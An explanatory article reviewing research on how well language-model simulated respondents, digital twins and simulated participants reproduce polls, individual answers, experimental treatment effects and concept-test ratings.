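Verasight also compared its simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll. The simulated voters usually matched the poll on which groups leaned more toward which party (a correlation of 0.79), but they understated the differences between groups. They did worst with young people, independents who didn't lean toward either party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Party and past behaviour are least informative about these voters, who are often the ones campaigns most want to know about.

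The researchers also predicted answers to several questions in the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that had not yet come out. Its results will show how well the method predicts unpublished survey answers in addition to votes.

### Pew's experiment

On 30 September 2026, Pew Research Center published its own test of whether AI-generated data could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. Its researchers built digital twins, gave them profile information and compared their answers with public opinion. They separately examined topical questions, the simulated respondents' certainty and factual knowledge, and how much the results changed with the choice of model.

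Smith reports that the simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use simulated respondents in place of people whom pollsters struggle to reach. Verasight's first study had similar trouble, with average errors of about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents.

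Pew and Verasight found some errors in opposite directions. Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, whereas THESEUS made Democrats and Republicans too similar. Both could be right, because THESEUS didn't have this problem with other groups that mostly vote one way, such as Black voters. THESEUS also averages probabilities, which may have made differences smaller than they would be if the model had to choose one answer per person.

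### Results in the method's favour

The most favourable academic results come from Chile. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) used a 2024 face-to-face survey of 1,482 people, with a response rate of 61.3 percent. They had four models answer 16 questions as each person, based on either a demographic profile or one that also included political interest and ideology. They then compared each simulated answer with the real person's, which is a harder test than comparing averages.

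On questions about trust in institutions, such as the police or Congress, the best results were above 0.90 on both accuracy and F1. F1 combines precision (the share of people the model placed in a category who belonged there) with recall (the share of people who belonged there that the model correctly identified). The models did much worse on questions about whether democracy is always preferable and whether the economy would improve in the next year.

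The models matched the survey especially well on trust in political parties and Congress, which most Chileans distrust, so these results may be easier to achieve than they look. If 95 of 100 people distrust the parties, a model that answers "distrust" for everyone is right 95 times, and its F1 for that answer is 0.97. It would estimate overall opinion well but couldn't identify the five people who disagree. Pollsters already know that Chileans distrust their parties, so the harder test is whether the models' answers would change if Chileans stopped distrusting them.

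The study found little sign of bias by gender or between cities and the countryside. The method did no worse for any age group than for the youngest adults, and slightly better for people aged 45 to 59. But the researchers didn't test for differences by education or social class. They recommend the method mainly for exploratory work and as a complement to surveys.

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) ran a similar test in Singapore with GPT-5.4 in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*. They gave the model 14 traits, including religion, job and the language spoken at home, for each of 2,012 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. The model then answered eight questions about immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion are justifiable.

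Lam and colleagues call the simulated averages "moderately faithful". The simulated and real averages typically differed by 0.37 to 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). That is close enough to tell which acts Singaporeans accept more readily, but a second real survey of the same size would typically be off by only about 0.02. The simulated answers matched the corresponding real person's about 40 percent of the time.

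Some of the errors clearly come from the model giving answers that are too socially acceptable. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), real Singaporeans rated claiming government benefits they weren't entitled to at 2.51 on average, while practically every simulated person rated it 1. Nearly all the simulated people also agreed that immigrants fill important jobs, but real opinion was divided. However, the simulated average for euthanasia was 4.10 in one version of the test, compared with a real average of 4.06.

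Researchers usually put survey questions to a model one at a time or in small groups, repeating the persona each time. Lam and colleagues' main finding was that asking all the questions at once was at least as accurate and halved the cost, from $604 to $302 for about 60,000 completed questionnaires. Most users could spend far less, because extra simulated people add so little.

Vendors report much better results. StatSocial's *The proof behind the panel* (2026) advertises a mean absolute error of 3.3 points alongside a count of more than 40 studies. Typical online panels that anyone can join have an error of 5 to 6 points, by its comparison. The company says it builds each digital twin from the observed behaviour of a real, anonymous person. Such data might well be more informative than demographic traits for questions about shopping or television.

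However, StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* gives the 3.3-point average error for "core behavioral surveys" on topics such as media, sports and finance. It also reports that 19 of the 40 or so surveys, or 48 percent, had errors below 5 points. Since the rest had errors of at least 5 points, those 19 would need to average about 1.4 points or less, as good as a large real poll, for the overall average to be 3.3. The average across all the surveys is therefore probably well above 3.3.

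StatSocial also advertises that its twins came within 0.7 points of both candidates' shares of the 2024 popular vote. The election result has been public since 2024, so this match is weak evidence that the twins could predict the next election.

### Who is doing the testing

Verasight sells surveys of real people and would lose business if simulated ones worked well. One of the three researchers behind THESEUS also buys its polls. These interests are a reason to check whether the researchers tried hard enough to make the simulation succeed. In their favour, they published the full prompt and the error for every question, reported that two results were nearly as good as a real poll, and acknowledged the improvements over their earlier attempts. A company with more money and a model trained on survey data might still do better.

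Pew Research Center is a nonprofit, but it isn't neutral on this question. It runs its own large survey panel, and its policy, stated in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026), rules out using AI to create or model public opinion.

StatSocial sells simulated panels, and Empiria Lab and Pular Consulting paid for the Chilean study. That funding doesn't make the Chilean results wrong, and the researchers were frank about the study's limits, but a buyer should give more weight to evidence that others can check. StatSocial's one-page advertisement lists the organisations whose surveys it used as benchmarks, but not which questions it used or how it chose them.

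A vendor could answer most of these doubts cheaply by doing what Verasight did before the Senate elections. The vendor could publish its predictions for a survey that is still in the field, including questions pollsters have never asked, and let others score them.

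## Can a model predict what one particular person will say?

A simulated poll can get the overall result right while getting many individuals wrong. But a company that wants to predict how a customer would have answered skipped questions, or an app that negotiates on someone's behalf, needs a model that is right about that particular person. The main attempt to build one is the digital twin, a model meant to answer as a specific person would. Digital twins work fairly well when the person has already said something closely related to the question. On most other questions, they barely distinguish one person from another.

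### How to build a twin

Some twins are built from interviews. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults who matched the country's mix of ages, races, regions, education levels and party loyalties. An AI interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours. It took its main questions, such as a request for the person's life story, from an existing research project and made up follow-ups as it went. The transcripts average about 6,500 words.

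The researchers put the whole transcript in the twin's prompt and add the question. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park says the model is "trying to role-play as the person it just interviewed".

The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers dropped questions that overlapped heavily with the interview, then compared the twins' answers to the remaining questions with the participants' own. The paper was originally called *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

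Other twins are built from questionnaire answers. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) paid 2,058 Americans $37 each to answer about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and shopping, which took nearly two and a half hours over four sessions. Each twin's prompt lists the questions, the options and the person's answers. The researchers left 88 questions out of the prompts, had the twins answer those, and asked the people the same 88 again in the last session.

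### What does 85 percent accuracy mean?

The best-known figure for digital twins is the 85 percent in Park and colleagues' original paper. It's easy to read this as the share of answers the twins got right, but it is a ratio:

relative accuracy = the twin's accuracy / the person's own consistency when asked again

If a woman repeats 80 percent of her answers two weeks later and her digital twin matches 68 percent of them, the twin's relative accuracy is 68 / 80, or 85 percent. Dividing by 80 is reasonable because her own consistency serves as the human ceiling.

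A person's twin can score well without containing any information about that person. Suppose 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, and people give the same answer 90 percent of the time when asked again. If every twin answers yes, the twins are 80 percent accurate and their relative accuracy is 80 / 90, or 89 percent, even though their answers don't distinguish one person from another.

Park and colleagues report enough data in the current version of their paper to show how much this matters. The right-hand column gives each accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency.

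| How the answer was predicted | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer therefore already gives a relative accuracy of about 75 percent. In raw accuracy, that guess falls about 20 points short of people's own consistency. The interview twins gain 10 of those points, and twins with both sources gain 13.5, or two thirds. The twins do capture real information about individuals, but less than relative accuracies of 87 and 92 percent suggest.

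Toubia and colleagues' twins had a similar relative accuracy of about 88 percent, which is their accuracy of 71.7 percent divided by a human consistency of 81.7 percent. But the researchers also gave credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of six, so it scores 83 percent. Random guesses are 59 percent accurate when scored this way.

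Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reconstructed this test and added a baseline that predicts the average human answer to each question for everybody. It reached a relative accuracy of 92.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the twins. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, because only it had other people's answers to the question, but a company that ran a small poll would have that average too.

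### Putting the twins to new questions

Peng and Toubia's group at Columbia University then gave its own twins a harder test. It invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new preregistered studies on subjects such as misinformation, privacy, luxury goods and hiring. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article.

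For each outcome, they also calculated a correlation, which measures whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. A model can't get a positive correlation by predicting the same answer for everybody.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to about 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic traits | 74.6% | 0.15 |
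| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random guess, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over a generic model, and by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points over a model given demographic traits. They improved the correlation more, but it was still only 0.20, which means the twins account for about 4 percent (0.20 squared) of the variation between people on a typical question. This doesn't settle how useful the twins would be to a pollster who also has some real answers.

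Correlation can improve while accuracy hardly changes. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic traits might predict 3 for both, and twins given all the answers might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

Using a better model didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best result, a correlation of 0.23, came from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran the original Twin-2K-500 test on six models, some of them newer, and got accuracies of 68 to 72 percent, no better than Toubia and colleagues had. Most correlations for single questions were below 0.30.

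Zhang and Ma found much higher correlations when they compared answers across questions for one person at a time. This method can also make a twin look better than it is. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that they love their children than that they enjoy filing taxes, so a twin that has only learned which statements are popular will give answers that correlate quite well with each person's.

### Five distortions

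Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five kinds. One is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to the generic model's answers than to the answers of the people they were imitating. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same tendency in personality questionnaires, where many models' predictions stayed near what they would predict for people in general.

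The twins' answers are also stereotyped. When they differ from the generic model's, they mostly shift toward what that model predicts from traits such as age, education and party. On average, the full twins' answers differed from the demographic twins' by 13 percent of the scale and from the real people's by 25 percent. The several hundred other answers in the prompt had surprisingly little effect.

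Representation bias means that the twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. They did better for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views, so a company that relied on them would understand its richer customers better than its poorer ones.

Ideological bias is a consistent lean in the content of the answers. The twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, more willing to pay taxes for better health care, and more accepting of employers who use algorithms to choose staff. Peng and colleagues call these leanings "pro-human" and "pro-technology", and they don't correspond neatly to the political left and right.

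The last distortion is hyper-rationality, in which the models' answers show more knowledge and better reasoning than people's. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. They also described a flu that kills 10 percent of the people who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of twins. Toubia and colleagues suggest that the twins' answers may also reflect more trust in doctors than people have.

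### Do interviews avoid these problems?

Peng and colleagues criticised the interview study because outsiders couldn't see its data or check how closely the interviews resembled the test questions. If someone tells the interviewer that she goes to church every Sunday, her simulated twin can answer a question about religion with little inference.

In the current version of their paper, Park and colleagues report that the transcripts state the answer to about one test question in ten and give some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a man who mentions that he is a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. I don't think this invalidates the result, since a twin is meant to draw on what the person has said. But it means that the accuracy applies to questions about subjects the interview covered.

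They also repeated some of Peng and colleagues' tests. A twin given only demographic traits agreed with a generic model 75 percent of the time and with the real person 61 percent. A twin given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic model 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent. So these twins do depart from the generic model, and their answers are closer to the real person's.

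The twins did no better at predicting what people did with money. Participants played five games with real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with both sources were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality?* that two hours seemed enough to get "a sense of your attitudes", but the game results suggest that it captures little beyond them.

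When the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each two-hour transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so most of the benefit didn't depend on having the full two hours.

### Why richer descriptions help so little

Randomness in people's answers explains only part of the twins' poor performance. Ahn and colleagues measured it using the questions that Twin-2K-500 asked twice, on average about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer. About 61 percent of the variation in these deviations persisted when people answered again, and 39 percent was noise. A perfect twin could therefore explain up to 61 percent of the variation, but the real twins explained about 5 percent.

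Of the 61 points in the persistent part, 6 come from some people's general tendency to give higher answers than others to nearly everything. The other 55 are specific to the question. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency and only a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of that part.

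More detailed prompts improve predictions, but from a very low base. In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, the model explained 0.1 percent of the variation in deviations with no information about the person, 2.2 percent with demographic traits and 4.4 percent with all the earlier answers.

This also explains how twins that contain some information about individuals can lose to a plain average. Suppose the twins' average answer is exactly right. Then

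twin's squared error / squared error of predicting the average = 1 + s² − 2rs

where r is the correlation with real people and s is the spread of the twins' answers as a share of the spread of people's answers. In the 19 studies, s was typically 0.63. With r at 0.20, the result is 1 + 0.40 − 0.25, or 1.15, so the twins' squared error is 15 percent larger. The twins are too similar to pass for a real sample, yet they still differ from one another more than their weak information about individuals justifies. If someone shrank their differences until s was 0.20, the ratio would fall to 0.96, and the twins would beat the average by 4 percent.

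The result depends heavily on the topic. The twins recovered about 24 percent of the question-specific part on ten questions about support for policies, but about 1 percent on the other 29 questions in the comparison. The prompts included people's party and ideology, which help predict views on policies but not much else.

Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the earlier answers lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it, but their figures suggest that both are partly true. An ordinary statistical method, trained on the same records and on other people's answers to the question, explained two to three times as much variation as the twins did. It still explained only 9 percent of the variation in the 19 studies and 15 percent in Twin-2K-500.

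Training the model further on human answers raised the spread of the twins' answers in the 19 studies from 63 to 93 percent of the real spread, but it made the twins worse at predicting individuals. Park and colleagues raised accuracy to 75.2 percent with further training, but they trained their model on other participants' answers to the same questions it then had to predict.

### Predicting one set of answers from another

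Most of this evidence is American, but *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan, taken after the January 2024 presidential election. Given a person's demographic traits and answers to 28 questions, three open models predicted the same person's answers to 14 others.

The best language model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52.1 percent of the time. A random forest, a standard statistical model that combines many decision trees, was right 58.3 percent of the time after training on about 960 other people from the survey. Ku and colleagues point out that the language model reached roughly 90 percent of the random forest's accuracy without any such training.

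The ratio is misleadingly high for the same reason as before. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 46.6 percent of the time, which is 80 percent of the random forest's accuracy. The prompts also told the models how the population had answered each question, so they didn't have to work out which answers were common. Using the individual's answers raised accuracy above the 46.6 percent baseline by 5.5 points for the language model and 11.7 points for the random forest.

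Accuracy again varied widely with the subject. The three models averaged 67 percent on which party would do most to improve welfare, because party loyalty largely determines people's answers. The random forest scored 66 percent. On whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China, the models averaged 23 percent and the random forest scored 56.

The score is low partly because people placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10 and only an exact match counted, but the random forest had the same format. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on such a sensitive subject. I'm not convinced, because hedging should bunch the answers near the middle, and two of the three models spread their answers more widely than real people did.

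### What happens when circumstances change?

An assistant that acts for someone will also face situations that person has never discussed. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, who interviewed 54 people about universal health care, public surveillance and denser housing. Models then had to infer each person's current views and predict their answers in new hypothetical situations.

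The best model correctly predicted people's current views 77.6 percent of the time, but their answers about new situations only 68.6 percent of the time. When people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 85.7 percent of the time. The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8 to 63.1 percent. Longer interviews didn't reliably improve accuracy further, and one model's accuracy fell from 61.8 to 59.0 percent as the interviews went on.

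On health care, GPT-4o was right about whether a person would change their view only 49.4 percent of the time, but when it predicted a change, it got the direction right 88.9 percent of the time. Someone can explain in an interview why she supports universal health care without revealing how large a tax rise would change her mind, and she may not know herself.

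## Can simulated participants predict the results of experiments?

Many organisations care more about what would change people's minds than about what people think now. To find out, a researcher can split people into two groups at random, show one group a message and then ask both groups the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. A simulation replaces the people with a language model given persona prompts, half of which include the message. Language models are often good at predicting which treatments will work better, but much less reliable at predicting how large the effects will be.

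### Why an effect is a different target

Suppose 50 percent of people say they will get a flu vaccine, and 54 percent say so after reading a message from a doctor. Two simulations of this experiment give the following results:

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50% | 54% | 4 points |
| Simulation A | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| Simulation B | 51% | 59% | 8 points |

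Simulation A is 12 points too high in both groups. The errors cancel, so it gets the effect exactly right, but it would be a poor substitute for a poll. Simulation B is off by only 1 point in one group and 5 in the other, but its estimate of the effect is twice the true size.

Errors cancel only if the treatment doesn't change them. If simulated participants are generally too keen on vaccines, that probably affects both groups about equally. But if those shown the doctor's message all respond as though they had read it carefully, when real people skim, the error affects only that group.

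Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how often accuracy in predicting people's answers goes together with accuracy in predicting treatment effects. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none. Three small language models simulated each participant. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of people's answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same as those of simple regressions (23 to 24 points). But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

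Making simulated people more realistic could make their predictions of treatment effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added real answers from six similar people to each prompt, the models predicted individuals better, but their errors on treatment effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. For effects on the number of trees, up to eight, that people would work to have planted, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Larger models may do better, and all three of the study's datasets were about climate change.

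### Replicating famous experiments

Early work tried to reproduce classic studies. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) ran four replications, which they called "Turing experiments", in behavioural economics, psycholinguistics, social psychology and collective intelligence, according to *Simulating Public Opinion*. The models reproduced many human patterns, and larger models often did so more faithfully. But in the collective-intelligence study, which asked for estimates of general-knowledge quantities, some newer models gave correct answers almost every time, which real crowds don't.

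In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), the economist John Horton gave GPT-3 questions from well-known economics papers, such as whether a hardware shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm. He varied the price rise and the simulated person's politics to see whether the answers changed sensibly. He thought simulations could cheaply show which experiments were worth running, but didn't expect them to replace experiments.

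Models are trained on text about famous experiments, so they may reproduce the results from memory, as they may with published polls. A better test uses experiments whose results can't have been in the model's training data.

### Seventy survey experiments

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of this kind. It used 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that the collection contains only experiments that worked. The team gave GPT-4 a description of a person, the material that a participant would have seen and the survey question. They then averaged its answers for each group and took the difference between the averages as the predicted effect.

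An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. The correlation was 0.90 for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result.

GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled guesses of human forecasters. The economist Steve Bickley points out that combining the two sets of forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that GPT-4 and people make somewhat different mistakes. GPT-4 also matched experts in a smaller test in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024). Its forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts. The correlation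 for GPT-3.5, its predecessor, was 0.07.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested their method on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments for the same problem. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. Megastudies are closer to the problem of a company or health agency choosing the best of 20 versions of a message. Predicting that a strong treatment in one experiment will beat a weak one in another is easier than ranking 20 similar messages.

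### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation doesn't show this overestimate, just as it doesn't show that an LLM judge scores every answer 20 points too high.

A model that always predicts twice the real effect is as far off as one that always predicts no effect. If the real effect is 3 points, predictions of 6 and 0 are both off by 3.

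*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed 156 of GPT-4's predictions of experimental effects. Their squared error was only 10 percent smaller than the error from predicting zero every time. Shrinking each prediction by a factor estimated from the other experiments raised that improvement to 66 percent. The predictions therefore contained useful information about the effects, but on the wrong scale.

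They also counted how many predictions matched the real effect, meaning that the data were precise enough to show that the two differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 effects, while always predicting zero matched 72, because many real effects are small. However, GPT-4 matched 16 effects that the zero prediction missed, which is better evidence in its favor, because a simulation that ignored the treatments and produced only random noise would be expected to match between one and two of those.

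Halving every model's predictions wouldn't be a safe fix, because simulations can also underestimate effects. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. Real people's beliefs about what others think shifted by 0.35 standard deviations, while simulated people's beliefs shifted by only 0.07. Three of Claude's four predictions about what people intended to do matched the real effects, but predicting no effect each time would have matched all four.

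### More experiments, and models trained on them

Other researchers have tested models on much larger collections of experiments. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, for example when a discount persuades new customers but not regular ones. Companies need this information to target their messages. In another project, GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78 percent of 276 field experiments, which take place in everyday settings. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that it did worse on studies of gender and on studies outside the West.

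Some groups have trained models on experimental data instead of relying on what the models learned from general text. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), using 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions were 36 percent better aligned with the distribution of human answers in studies that were not in its training data. This is encouraging, but Li and Ji's results show that predicting answers better doesn't guarantee better estimates of effects.

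The most ambitious of these is Centaur, the model that rated shaming an elder and shaving him as morally equivalent. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in nearly all of the 160 experiments in its training data. They suggested using it to try out experiments before running them with people.

Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting a choice is easier than simulating a participant. Suppose someone choosing between two slot machines has picked the left one nine times in a row. A model that sees those choices can predict the tenth without knowing why the person likes the left machine. A simulated participant has to make all ten choices itself. When Centaur had to generate its own choices, its behaviour diverged systematically from people's.

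Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur follows a task's instructions by replacing the task description with an order to choose option A. Centaur kept giving the answers from the original experiments. A model that doesn't respond to changed instructions is a poor guide to the effect of a new treatment, which is often just a change in what participants read. Centaur could still be useful for predicting the results of experiments like those it trained on.

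### Predicting results before anyone publishes them

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a working paper from the labour economics institute IZA, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied how people trade income against length of life. They showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied details such as household income and age at death (60 to 90) to estimate how much each one changed people's choices, and so how much income an extra year of life was worth to them. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the human results were public.

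Because of this timing, GPT-5.4 could not have memorised the results. It may still have drawn on economists' earlier estimates of what people will pay for a longer or safer life, rather than working out people's preferences from scratch. The comparison also doesn't test whether people's hypothetical choices match the ones they make in real life.

Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed on which they preferred 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person 66 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 68 percent when it reasoned first. The model agreed more often because it mostly picks the story that the majority prefers, while individual people's answers are noisy. When people made the same choice again four weeks later, they gave the same answer only 74 percent of the time.

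GPT-5.4 was less accurate on the trade-offs behind people's choices. Relative to income, it valued a longer life about 45 percent more than people did when it answered immediately, though the estimates are imprecise and this gap could be chance. When it reasoned first, it valued a longer life about 127 percent more. Reasoning therefore made it better at predicting choices but worse at estimating the trade-offs. Telling the model each person's age, family situation and attitudes to money, work and risk didn't noticeably help.

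Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked recent models to predict the effects of experiments directly, without simulating participants. She gave them the plans that economists had registered for their experiments. One question was how a pricing experiment would change the share of an online shop's visitors who bought something. For each model, she used only papers that came out after its training data ended.

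The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.05 standard deviations. It overstated effects only slightly. After allowing for sampling error in the real results, its squared error was 62 percent smaller than if it had always predicted zero.

This is much better than GPT-4's unadjusted predictions, though the experiments were different. But the effects were small too, typically about 0.20 standard deviations, and the same figures imply a typical error of about 0.12. Vivalt's results also suggest that a company that only wants a forecast may not need to simulate a thousand people.

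### Which uses hold up?

The best-supported use of these predictions is choosing what to test. A health agency with 20 draft messages could drop the 15 that do worst in simulation and test the other five on real people. As with trying out survey questions, a mistake does little harm, although the agency may never find out that it discarded a good message. Li and Ji also recommend using simulated effects for screening rather than as estimates of real effects.

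Vivalt's models gave a range for each effect as well as a single forecast, and researchers can use both to choose which treatments to test. Suppose one message will almost certainly add 2 points, and another will probably add 1 but might add 10. The second may be the better one to test. Ranking treatments by the high end of the range instead of the single forecast would change 21 to 40 percent of the choices for a researcher picking the top tenth.

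Screening messages with simulated participants is safer for attitudes than for behaviour. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to weaken or reverse their arguments, the simulated effects on beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but the effects on tree planting followed no consistent pattern. Beliefs also predicted actions much more strongly in the simulations than in real life, so a message that changed beliefs would seem to change behaviour too.

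People can also use the rankings to cause harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccines. As Bickley notes, a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set.

Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* discusses using simulated participants to plan the size of an experiment. This is riskier, because the number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a researcher needs about 400 people in each group. If the real effect is half that, each group needs about 1,600. With only 400, the chance of detecting it is about 29 percent, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the treatment doesn't work.

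Acting on a simulated effect without running an experiment is riskier still. Suppose a hospital will pay for reminder letters only if they raise attendance by at least 4 percentage points. If a simulation predicts 6 and the real effect is 3, the hospital will spend the money when it shouldn't. Knowing that these letters work better than a different letter doesn't help. The hospital needs a trial, or at least data from enough real patients to correct the simulation's estimate.

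## Can simulated users test a product or an AI assistant?

Before launching a product, companies often ask people to react to the idea or try it out. In a concept test, people read about a product and say whether they would buy it. In a usability test, they try to do something with it, such as change a delivery address, while researchers watch where they get stuck. Developers of AI assistants also need people to talk with the assistant. Language models can simulate all of these people. They are fairly good at ranking product ideas, but they get stuck less often than real people and are easier to deal with, so they miss many of the problems the tests are meant to find.

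### Concept tests

The best evidence on concept tests comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), which compared simulated answers with those of 9,300 respondents to 57 Colgate-Palmolive surveys. In each survey, 150 to 400 Americans saw a slide describing one product and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it. The researchers showed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same slides, with persona prompts based on the respondents' ages, incomes and other traits.

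When the researchers asked for a number, the models usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most real people answered 4 or 5. So the researchers developed a method called semantic similarity rating:

1. The model writes a short reaction to the product in its own words.
2. A second model, called an embedding model, turns texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program uses these to measure how similar the reaction is to five reference sentences, one for each rating. The sentence for 1 might be "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it."
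3. The program subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and turns the results into percentages.

Suppose a simulated shopper writes "I'd probably buy it, though it's a bit expensive", and its similarities to the reference sentences for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.70. Subtracting the lowest similarity, 0.60, leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. Dividing each by their total gives the ratings 0, 7, 20, 40 and 33 percent, for an average rating of 4.0. Without the subtraction, every rating would get between 18 and 22 percent, because an embedding model gives all sentences about buying something similar scores.

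This made the simulated answers much more realistic. When GPT-4o gave ratings directly, the largest error in the share of answers at or below any point on the scale was typically 74 percentage points. With the new method, it was typically 12 points.

The ranking of the products also improved. As a benchmark, the researchers repeatedly split each survey's respondents into two random halves and calculated how closely the halves agreed about which products were more appealing. The correlation between simulated and real averages was 0.72, which is 90 percent of the correlation between the two halves. As Popular AI points out, this doesn't mean that the models got 90 percent of people's answers right.

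As with LLM judges, a very good model could beat this human benchmark. A model that knew each product's true average would have no sampling error in its predictions. If the halves correlated at 0.80, that model would correlate with either half at √0.80, or about 0.89, which is 112 percent of the benchmark.

Still, the result is impressive for models that had no access to the survey answers. The simulated shoppers reached 88 percent of the benchmark, while a standard statistical model trained on half of the surveys and tested on the other half reached only 65 percent.

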